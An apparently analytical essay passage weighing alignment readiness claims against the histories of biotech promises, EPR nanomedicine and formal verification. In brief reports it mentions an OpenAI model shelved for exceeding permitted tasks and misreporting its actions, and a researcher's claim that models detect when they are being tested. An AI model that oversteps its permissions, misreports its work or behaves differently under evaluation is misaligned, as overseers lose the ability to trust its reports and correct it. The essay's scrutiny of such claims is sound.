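Securities law helps explain such frankness. In the United States, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the prospectus contains an important false statement or misleads them by leaving out an important fact. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that calls its models safe in a prospectus and then has a disaster could owe investors a great deal of money, which can give it a financial incentive to list what might go wrong rather than reassure investors.

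Securities law offers limited protection against premature claims about alignment. It protects investors, who lose money if the share price falls, but a technique can fail customers without moving the price. Courts also tend to assume that no sensible investor would rely on vague praise, which gives companies another reason to prefer "industry-leading safety" to a failure rate. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews a prospectus before the shares go on sale but does not vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

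Some readers thought the document still understated the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He argues that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to pay for safety. Nolan and Mowshowitz can describe the same text so differently because a warning that is extraordinary for a share offering can still be mild compared with what the company's own researchers say.

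Anthropic's legal structure is meant to limit the influence of shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, many of whom own shares, can together overrule the trust. The structure may help with large decisions, such as whether to release a model, but it has little effect on how a researcher or a marketing department words a claim.

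People disagree about whether Anthropic's safety culture can survive the listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture while growing to more than 5,000 employees. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A spokesperson responded that the company remained true to its vision and had set out to make AI companies compete on safety.

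Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest as well. The complaints are mostly about Anthropic's direction, and none names a technique that the company called ready too soon. They are a reason to examine its claims more closely, but they don't establish whether any of those claims is wrong.

### A resignation two months before vesting

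Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for four months and that shares begin to vest after six, so by his own account he left with none. Anthropic had already announced filing a confidential draft prospectus, so he knew a listing was possible. He did not say how much the shares would have been worth.

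"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry is unlikely to raise their value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that his forecast is accurate.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, so his account gives little support to the idea that shares had already corrupted safety work there. He feared what would happen next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His most useful remark for judging readiness claims was that the models detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact".

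Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, stayed at the company but replied that Coxon was correct and that it had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said this about ten weeks before the largest payday in the company's history. If a coming listing reliably kept employees from voicing doubts about alignment, someone as senior as Hubinger would have been among the first to keep quiet. His frankness is weaker evidence about lower-ranking colleagues, who may feel less free to speak.

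### A shelved model and two calls to slow down

Later that month OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over alignment concerns. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

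This counts against the idea that a company will always find a way to call its model aligned when there is money to make. Somebody reported a bad test result, and managers acted on it weeks before the launch. But OpenAI designed the tests and chose the pass mark itself. Comparing a model with the previous one can show that the new one is worse, but not that the previous one was safe enough. Outsiders also cannot tell how many earlier models only just passed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

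Earlier in September, shortly after Coxon resigned, the heads of both companies had called for AI development to slow down. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would delay its listing. A delay postpones the day when staff and investors can easily sell their shares, so a company that cared only about an early exit would be unlikely to choose it. The calls are less clear evidence of the companies' motives than the delay, because a slower industry might also suit companies that are already ahead.

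Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks later. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. Amodei may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still believe that Anthropic cannot go first. Until the other companies agree, his position costs shareholders very little.

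## What became of early promises in biotechnology and nanotechnology

When the person making a claim owns shares or faces a deadline, there is more reason to examine the claim closely, but this doesn't show how often such claims come true. Estimating that requires a base rate, the proportion of similar past claims that proved true. Alignment research is too young to provide one for its long-range promises. The early promises about biotechnology and nanotechnology are decades old, and several researchers have checked how they turned out.

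A count of how many early promises came true is fair only if the researcher chooses from the promises made at the time. If she starts from the ones people still talk about, she will find too many successes. She also has to decide beforehand what counts as success and allow enough years for it to happen.

### 101 promises, twenty years later

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) collected 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The articles came from six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. The researchers then checked whether the promised interventions had been licensed or tested in published randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment.

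| Outcome by October 2002 | Technologies | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| In wide use | 1 | 1% |

In 1983, each of these 101 articles had about a one in twenty chance of leading to a licensed treatment within two decades. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The odds were much better for technologies that had a favourable trial, since 5 of those 19 (26%) obtained a licence. Leike's statement that a human-level automated alignment researcher is "in sight" should be compared with all 101 articles, while an alignment technique that has already passed a demanding test has more in common with the 19.

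Waiting longer would probably not have changed the result much. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues found that a technology that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to do so later.

A second count gives a higher rate. Lalu, Montroy and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, report that Hackam and Redelmeier followed 76 promising studies published in seven leading journals between 1980 and 2000. Of the treatments studied, 42 entered clinical trials and 8, or about 10% of the total, won approval. But Hackam and Redelmeier included only studies with more than 500 citations. Studies are cited partly because their treatments go on to trials, so this criterion selected to some extent for success. Estimating a base rate from the best-known alignment papers would introduce the same bias.

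Industry involvement in the original article was the strongest predictor of clinical testing. When an author worked in industry, testing came about eight times faster (confidence interval 3 to 19). In *Materializing research promises* (2004), Ioannidis suggests that companies develop research they have joined from the start and seldom pick up findings made without them. Companies may also be good at joining projects that would have succeeded anyway.

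Authors with industry ties were the most likely to see their promises tested, which counts against treating a commercial interest as the sign of an empty promise. A tested promise can still fail, however, and company money may affect how people read the results. Ioannidis cites a comparison of economic studies of cancer treatments, in which 5% of company-sponsored studies concluded that a treatment was not worth its cost, against 38% of those with non-profit sponsors. Companies may choose to study their better products, which would explain part of that gap.

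### Hard problems and inflated promises

The scientists could have been completely honest even though only 5% of their findings succeeded. If they had given each finding in the 101 articles a 5% chance of leading to a licensed treatment, they would have been right. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues recorded that an article contained a promise. Measuring exaggeration would also require knowing how confident the scientists were, and they seldom attach a probability or a date to such statements.

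Nobody knows whether the 74 technologies without a published randomised trial worked, so the 5% figure also does not measure how many of the treatments were effective. Some may have been good ideas that no company wanted to pay for. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the others. People apparently did not use the animal results to choose which treatments to test in humans, so they may have passed over effective ones.

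A favourable trial can also be a fluke. Ioannidis works through a case in which one treatment is effective for every ten that are not, and the trials are so small that they detect a real effect only 20% of the time. Among 1,100 such treatments, the trials would correctly favour 20 of the 100 that work. They would also favour 50 of the 1,000 that don't, because by convention a trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Only 20 of the 70 favourable results, fewer than 30%, would then be right. Some of the 19 technologies with a favourable trial may therefore have been useless.

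Part of the failure was probably sincere overconfidence. Ioannidis thinks basic scientists often made their claims too early because they had too simple a picture of disease. Research in the 1980s and 1990s tended to follow one or a few biological pathways, but most common illnesses involve dozens or hundreds of genes. A scientist who believed in the simple picture would have promised too much even with no career to advance. Incentives could still have mattered, by offering little reward for looking for the complications.

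Telling an inflated promise from a hard problem requires knowing what the claimant knew at the time. If a promise failed because of a result nobody could have foreseen, that doesn't count against the claimant's honesty, but it looks worse if the reason was already in the published literature. In the best-documented case in nanomedicine (the use of very small particles and structures in treatment), the reason for the failure had already been published.

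### A cancer treatment that worked in mice

In 1986 the Japanese pharmacologists Matsumura and Maeda attached a cancer drug to a polymer, a long chain-like molecule, and found that it collected in the tumours of mice. They proposed that large molecules enter tumours because the blood vessels there grow chaotically and leak, and that the molecules stay because tumours drain poorly. They called this the enhanced permeability and retention effect, or EPR. If it also occurred in people, a drug on a particle of the right size would collect in tumours without other targeting and spare healthy tissue.

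Rasmussen and Kuch (2026) trace the history of the idea in *‘Nano scale [is] magic scale’*, a title taken from early funding calls of the US government's nanotechnology programme. Kuch gives a shorter account in *When the Spell Breaks*. The effect appeared reliably only in certain tumours transplanted into certain mice. Other tumours leaked less, and results varied considerably. As early as 1992, the pharmacologist Len Seymour wrote that discouraging results with liposomes, tiny fatty drug capsules, had dampened research on the approach.

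The American nanotechnology programme began in 2000, and its annual spending rose from about $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion by 2010. EPR gave funding agencies a health benefit to cite, chemists a design principle, and investors a platform for many drugs. Kuch calculates that more than a third of nanomedicine's projected market value came to depend on EPR, and says that dozens of startups relied on it.

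The most prominent startup was BIND Therapeutics, which Robert Langer, a celebrated inventor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded with Omid Farokhzad in 2006. It raised nearly $70 million privately and went public in 2013. In its prospectus, the company said its particles would reach tumours through EPR. In an early trial, two of three patients showed some response on indirect measures. The company treated this as promising and began three Phase II trials, and its valuation jumped. Like the young companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied, it had few other options.

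BIND dropped its prostate cancer programme in January 2016. In April it reported little or no benefit in lung cancer and in a trial covering several tumour types, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month. Pfizer bought what was left for $40 million, while investors had valued the company at more than $230 million at its peak. The drug-delivery researcher Fabienne Danhier concluded the same year that "the EPR effect works in rodents but not in humans".

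That verdict goes further than BIND's trials support. Most cancer drugs that enter Phase II fail there or later, as Kuch partly concedes, and a trial tests the drug, the dose and the particle together, so a failure doesn't show which of them caused it. The variation across tumours is better evidence against EPR as a general principle, and researchers had those results more than twenty years earlier.

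Kuch says nobody committed fraud. Scientists could get money by describing existing work as nanomedicine, reviewers risked their reputations by challenging famous laboratories, and universities wanted patent royalties. Each behaved sensibly given their position, and together they sustained a weak claim. He calls this "distributed complicity" and argues that a bankruptcy corrected the field because scientific criticism could not.

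In 1994 *Nature* announced on its cover a gene said to explain 75% of the inherited variation in bone density. According to Ioannidis, the team published a correction three years later, more than 100 mostly small studies tried to repeat the finding, and several pooled analyses supported it. Then a collaboration with a sample about 100 times as large as the original found that the gene explained less than 1% of the variation. Overturning the claim took roughly a decade and a study much bigger than any one laboratory could run.

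### From the model to the patient

Matsumura and Maeda's 1986 findings may be true of their mice, but using them to treat people requires three further assumptions. Human tumours must leak in the same way, enough of the drug must get in, and the extra dose must benefit the patient. If each assumption independently has an even chance of being right, the chance that all three hold is only one in eight. An investor who is impressed by the mouse result and treats the rest as detail will put the odds far too high.

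Test scenarios play the role in alignment research that mice played in research on EPR. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a near-zero score that did not fully carry over to situations unlike its training. Someone judging whether a technique is ready can list the assumptions that connect a test to actual use and find out which ones have been checked directly. For EPR, a direct check would have meant measuring how much of a particle dose reached the tumours of ordinary patients before anyone founded companies based on the effect.

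Kuch himself compares EPR to AI's "scaling laws", the regularities by which models improve as developers add data and computing power. He thinks these laws organise research and money much as EPR once did. The comparison is unconvincing because each larger model tests the regularity again, and the models have kept improving. The parallel is closer for a safety method that scores well on a familiar set of tests, since people can trust the scores for a long time without checking the behaviour they are supposed to represent.

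### Promises that moved closer

Nanotechnology is officially defined as the study and control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, remarks that a definition based on size has little appeal, and that grand visions supplied the appeal instead. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that would destroy cancer cells in the blood. Two decades later, there were few commercial nanotechnology products beyond carbon nanotubes and computer chips.

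For *Time Matters*, Selin (2006) spoke with 17 people in nanotechnology about when its benefits would come. A director of the California Nanotechnology Initiative told her that people in politics were more willing to give dates than scientists, who "know what they don't know". Others explained delays with a popular business theory in which a new product falls into a "chasm" between its first enthusiasts and ordinary customers. Selin observes that this theory lets managers and investors treat any broken promise as a matter of bad timing. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly makes a similar complaint about the "hype cycle", a well-known chart on which every technology passes through disappointment on its way to success. The chart treats disappointment as a normal stage, so nobody has to answer for the promise that caused it.

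By 2007, in Selin's account, people were deliberately shifting the meaning of "nanotechnology" towards present-day technology so that the field could begin to deliver. One way to do this is to count existing products. The head of a materials company interviewed for *Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013) said his firm had been making the same kinds of products for 50 years before it began to call itself a nanotechnology company. The products fitted the definition, but they were not Drexler's machines.

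Anyone judging whether a promise was kept should therefore check that the result matches what was promised. In alignment, too, a lesser result can be substituted for the promised one. A laboratory can raise money to make superintelligence safe, deliver chatbots that flatter their users less, and describe both as progress on alignment. The chatbots may be a real improvement and still not fulfill the original promise.

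Large promises can also cause trouble with regulators. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, recounts how the American programme defined its subject by "unique phenomena" at small scales. The Environmental Protection Agency has 90 days to assess a new chemical, and when data are missing it normally looks at similar substances already on sale. If a material really has unique properties, there may be no similar substance, and the standard safety tests may miss something. The claim that had attracted funding therefore gave officials grounds to ask for more evidence. Two standards bodies later stopped trying to define the unique phenomena and relied mainly on size.

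Joly notices that promoters often describe the same technology as a complete break with the past when they speak to investors, and as nothing out of the ordinary when people worry about the risks. Comparing such descriptions is also an easy check on an alignment method.

### Firms that used the word "nano"

Granqvist and colleagues measured how well the nanotechnology label matched firms' work. Between 2004 and 2006 they interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms with some reputation for nanotechnology. More than three-quarters of the firms were startups. From products, patents and other records, the researchers judged that only 31 of the 51 firms really worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres.

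Just over a third of the executives claimed the nanotechnology label outright, and a quarter rejected it. The others hedged, for example by going to nanotechnology conferences while denying that theirs was a nanotechnology firm. One founder used her company's full name, which included "Nano", with some audiences and its initials with others. Among executives whose firms lacked nanotechnology capability, 25% claimed the label and another 46% hedged. Among those whose firms had it, 46% claimed the label and most hedged or rejected it.

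These percentages imply that about 22 executives claimed the label and that about 16 of them (73%) came from capable firms, compared with about 59% of all executives in the sample. Hearing an executive claim the label should therefore have raised a listener's estimate of the chance that the firm was capable from 59% to 73%, which would have helped an investor only a little. Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant link between capability and use of the label, but with only 59 people in the sample, they could easily have missed a modest one.

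Labels from outsiders were no better. Among executives at capable firms, 65% said that investors, consultants or journalists called their company a nanotechnology firm, as did 62% at firms without the capability. The executives suspected that these outsiders wanted a new market to exist because they could sell services to it. Woolley, one of the three researchers, had earlier found that only 298 of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories, or 18%, had the capability.

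Money explains some of the overstatement. One executive said investors would put money into "everything that has the word 'nano' in it", though he avoided the label himself. Some firms with real capability also avoided it, because they thought investors would take it as a sign that they had no product, or because they expected a backlash. Whether a firm used the label was therefore a poor guide to its credibility, and it is better to look at measurements. That is harder with "aligned" than with "nano", because alignment has no agreed unit like the nanometre.

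### The case for making promises

Promises can coordinate people as well as attract money. Joly argues that they give laboratories, suppliers and regulators a shared idea of where a technology is heading, when each might otherwise wait for the others. Their work then improves the technology, because people learn by using it and others build things that work with it.

In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) thinks that early promises almost have to be exaggerated to win support, but he describes the harm this does. Many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, a company studying the nation's genes, after their government told them about its prospects. The shares later fell to less than a tenth of their original value. In Brown's discussion groups, people with Parkinson's disease described reading about one breakthrough after another and then hearing no more. One participant suggested that scientists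 wait to make general announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

Some late technologies do arrive. Selin's 2006 article listed voice recognition, the electric car and AI as technologies that people then described as stuck in the chasm, and all three are now in everyday use. Nanomedicine had a success soon after the disappointment with EPR, when the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines against COVID-19 used fatty nanoparticles to carry their active ingredient into cells. Langer had co-founded Moderna too. But Kuch points out that the vaccines worked by a different mechanism and did not vindicate EPR. A funder who had backed only EPR would have lost the money, even though patience with the whole field would have been right.

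Even when a promised technology arrives, the money spent waiting for it could have gone elsewhere. Joly gives the example of genetically modified crops, whose promise drew research away from other ways of improving farming, and nobody can now say how good those methods would have become.

The defence works better for funders than for people who must rely on a technology today. Suppose a funder backs 100 medical promises at $10 million each, 5% succeed, and each success is worth $400 million. The funder spends $1 billion and gets $2 billion of benefit, so promises with a 5% chance of success were well worth funding. But a hospital would be reckless to give patients all 100 treatments based on the same promises, and a committee deciding whether to release an AI model is in the hospital's position.

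Klaessig offers a sensible compromise. He would tolerate some early exaggeration if the people making the promise commit to gathering evidence and accept that it is due at definite points, such as a patent application or a regulator's review. OpenAI's Superalignment team did something like this when Leike said what it should have achieved after two years and after three. Without such deadlines, people can keep making a promise indefinitely, as they nearly did with EPR.

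### Applying the record to methods that take weeks to test

The 5% figure itself does not apply to alignment. Drug developers have to recruit patients, wait for outcomes and get a licence, and promising treatments can fail or run out of money at every stage. A team with access to a model can test an alignment method on thousands of simulated conversations within weeks, so it should find errors sooner and has less excuse for leaving a claim untested. Cost is a poor explanation for a technique going a year without an outside test, although lack of access to the model may be a good one.

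A drug's use in hospitals is some evidence that it works, because regulators normally have to approve it first. Companies can put an alignment method into a product without such approval. Counting the methods in use would therefore produce a much higher success rate than medicine's, but it would be little evidence that they work.

Human bodies change very slowly, which gives medicine an advantage that fast testing can't replace. A treatment that worked in a good trial in 2002 will probably work now. Alignment results are quicker to obtain, but they also go out of date sooner because developers replace their models so often.

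Speed does not help with promises about systems that do not exist yet. Anyone judging a plan to align superintelligence is in much the same position as a reader of *Nature* in 1983. Medicine's track record is a useful warning about such a plan, though it does not give exact odds.

A funder could pay for a proper base rate for methods that work on present models. Researchers would take every paper from one year of one conference that claimed to reduce some kind of misbehaviour, write down what would count as success, and test the methods on models released a year later. Even 30 papers would be informative. If half the claims held up, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%, which is wide, but the estimate would at least be about alignment. The researchers should include methods they could not get access to in the total and mark them as untested. In the medical count, 74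 of the 101 promises were untested, and leaving them out would have raised the success rate from 5% to 19%.

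## What formal verification proved and what was claimed for it

Nobody can test a computer system in every situation it will meet, so anyone evaluating one usually has to rely on samples and base rates. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification, and one proof can cover every possible input. Computer scientists have used it on programs and chips for decades, and the people selling the results have sometimes claimed more than the proofs showed. "Proved" has a fairly exact meaning, so readers can see where those claims went too far.

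### A correct proof of an unsafe pump

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller on request, and its specification limits it to 10 units per calendar day. The program keeps a running total, resets it to zero at midnight, and refuses any dose that would take the total above 10. The proof has two steps. First, the total is within the limit at midnight, because it is 0. Second, if the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the program checks that a dose fits before giving it. The total therefore never exceeds 10, however many requests arrive.

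The pump could still kill someone. A patient who receives 10 units just before midnight and 10 just after gets a double dose within minutes, even though the program has met its specification. A nurse might load a cartridge twice as strong as the designers assumed. The code that stores the total, which the proof did not cover, might lose it when someone changes the battery.

Harrison (2008) lists four layers in any formal verification project: what people require, the formal specification, the model of the design, and the actual system. The proof connects the specification to the model. People have to check the other connections by testing, inspection and judgement.

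### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s Britain's Ministry of Defence feared that hidden errors in computer hardware and software would cost lives. Three researchers at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), led by John Cullyer, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), even this chip was too complex for anyone to prove in one step that its circuit matched its specification. The team therefore described it at four levels of detail and planned to link them in a chain of proofs. The top level specified what each instruction should do, and the second gave the major steps for carrying it out. The third, the block model, described the chip's main components, and the fourth described its individual logic gates.

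RSRE paid Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to check the upper levels with a theorem prover, a program that makes every step of a proof explicit and checks it. Cullyer had linked the top two levels by hand in three weeks. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million steps, and it showed that Cullyer's second-level description was wrong. In one place the description had the chip check the previous instruction for errors instead of the one just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents.

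In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn says bluntly that her finished proof established little. Both levels of description used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check whether VIPER added correctly. The block model described the arithmetic, but partly in diagrams, which she had to translate into logic with some guesswork. Her first attempt swapped two line names but still gave plausible results, and she noticed the mistake only later. By May 1988 she had worked out what the block model did for every instruction, in more than 7 million steps, but had not proved that this matched the specification. She stopped there because finishing would have taken much more work for little research interest.

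| Link in the chain | What the researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to major steps | Complete machine-checked proof | Any check of the arithmetic |
| Specification to block model | Partial machine-checked proof | Proof that the results match |
| Block model to logic gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns cover every case |
| Logic gates to physical chip | Chips from two manufacturers, using different processes | Mathematics cannot supply this link |

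VIPER was already on sale by then. In a paper they began in late 1986, the designers wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level design conformed to the specification, though they made clear that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold software tools for VIPER, left this reservation out of its December 1987 brochure, which advertised the first commercially available microprocessor with "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. RSRE put the same claim on the registration form for a VIPER symposium. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it failsafe.

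Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, only about a description of one. An advertisement said that the gate-level design had been "proven to conform", which she thought could be called a false claim. She warned that the word "verified" must not give people a false sense of security where a failure could be catastrophic.

NASA commissioned a second opinion from Computational Logic, a Texas company. The resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) concluded that engineers had simulated VIPER extensively and checked it informally, but that it "has not been formally verified". It also found that the specification left out some of the chip's safety features, such as stopping when the memory failed to respond, so even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered them.

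Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

### Who gained from the wider wording

VIPER's sellers had good reason to want to call the chip "proved". In 1986 a British government advisory council had suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. A chip that already had a proof would have had an advantage in that market. *Proof and the computer*, a 1996 paper by MacKenzie, argues that commercial and regulatory pressures unintentionally tempt people to claim certainty, and that people must resist this temptation.

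Charter stood to gain sales, and the chip manufacturers stood to gain a new product. RSRE could show that it was meeting the government's goal of turning more defence research into commercial products. The press could report a British success in a field that American hardware dominated.

None of this proves that money changed the wording. The overstatement began in a technical paper by the designers, who knew the limits of their work, and it grew as others repeated the summary without the reservations. Charter may well have believed the overstated claim, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict of people who sell a technology they did not build. It spent much of its limited capital on VIPER, which would have been odd if it knew the central claim was false.

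The critics had interests too. RSRE was paying for Cohn's work when she found the flaws, so a simple theory of incentives would have predicted a kinder account. Brock and Hunt's employer was developing its own verified processor, and their report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavorably with it. That interest is a reason to check the report, but the report holds up well. Cohn had reached a similar conclusion, Cullyer wrote "agreed" many times in the margins of a draft, and VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, contributed a foreword accepting that more remained to be done.

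The claim of a complete proof was false, but VIPER may have been an excellent chip. MacKenzie reports that nobody had found a design error in the chips, despite an unprecedented amount of checking. The dispute over proof did not cause all of Charter's losses. VIPER was also too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred processors whose faults they already knew. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and a signalling system for Australian railway crossings had adopted it.

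### Arguments over whether programs can be proved correct

Computer scientists had been arguing about such claims for a decade. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, restated it, used it and connected it to other work. Even then mathematicians can be wrong: a proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo and his colleagues thought a proof about a program would never get this scrutiny because it is too long and dull for anyone to read.

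One critic, whom MacKenzie quotes, replied that he did not think "a general election" should decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing and preferred short ones that people can understand. According to a note on one of the published replies, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), De Millo and his colleagues offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. The note adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few such enthusiasts.

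The VIPER case supports each side on a different point. Cullyer's short hand proof was wrong, and a machine found the error, so a proof can get useful scrutiny without many human readers. But the theorem prover could not detect that Cohn had swapped two names in her description of the chip. Someone who knew what the designers meant had to read the description to catch that mistake.

James Fetzer made a different objection in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof can establish facts about a program as mathematics, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. Kershaw accepted this in his foreword and wrote that no one is strictly justified in claiming a proof of a physical device. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which are still worth doing. VIPER's designers had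 tried to deal with the physical risk in other ways, including using two manufacturers and developing a later version in which a pair of chips checked each other.

After Charter's lawsuit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended VIPER by arguing that most of mathematics would count as unproved by its critics' strict standard. This was a fair point about the word "proved", but part of the argument for VIPER was unfinished even by an ordinary mathematician's standard, because Cohn had found that the block model's additions, subtractions and comparisons were neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. In April 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued a standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a "formal proof" from a "rigorous argument", the kind a scientific journal would accept. Having to choose between those terms would have made it harder for Charter to write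 its brochure as it did.

### Where verified software fails

Sceptics of verification have also made poor forecasts. The Times Higher Education review *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002) said that 50 years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use. Within a decade there was a verified compiler that compared favourably with its competitors.

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. If it makes a mistake, a correct program can silently do the wrong thing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a tool they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the resulting versions and compared their answers. If one version's answer differed from the others, the compiler that produced it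 was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. They found no bugs in its middle stages, although they had found some there in all the other compilers. In a passage of their paper quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), they report that by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

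This readiness claim survived a serious outside test within its stated scope. Random testing cannot show that CompCert has no errors, but the same tool had found errors in every other compiler it tested, so its failure to find any within that scope is substantial evidence. CompCert still had faults of other kinds. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had evidently worked on the compiler says that later testing found cases in which it stopped with an internal error. That is annoying for a programmer but much safer than a wrong translation nobody notices.

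Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, deliberately corrupting network messages and files, and looking for faults known from similar software.

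| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could smuggle a second command inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved programs it had not checked |
| Specification or test case | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

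The faulty build tool belonged to the IronFleet system. It reported success whenever the program that checks proofs crashed, even if the code being checked contained a plainly false statement. IronFleet also shipped with incompatible files that made the checking program crash, so a developer could have seen a success message when nothing had been checked. InfoQ (2015) had reported that IronFleet ruled out a long list of errors, from integer overflow to bugs in rarely used recovery code. Fonseca and colleagues found none of those errors in IronFleet's server, so that claim held up as far as they could tell.

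The researchers also disagreed with IronFleet's developers over whether one of the 16 reported bugs was a bug. The specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice. The developers said they had known this and had never promised to prevent it, while the researchers thought most users would expect that promise. The proof could not settle this because the dispute was about what the specification should have said.

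For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. It is still impressive that the verified systems had no protocol bugs, although three research prototypes are a small sample.

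The study is also a useful case of researchers reporting faults in work close to their own. Xi Wang, one of its four authors, had helped create Verdi, one of the three systems, and eight of the 16 bugs were in it. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) had presented that system with the first machine-checked proof of its kind.

Fonseca and colleagues traced the faults to a few hundred lines of code at the boundaries of the proofs. Their testing tool, which focuses on those boundaries, could detect 13 of the 16 faults. A proof can therefore reduce the work of testing, because testers need not check what it covers.

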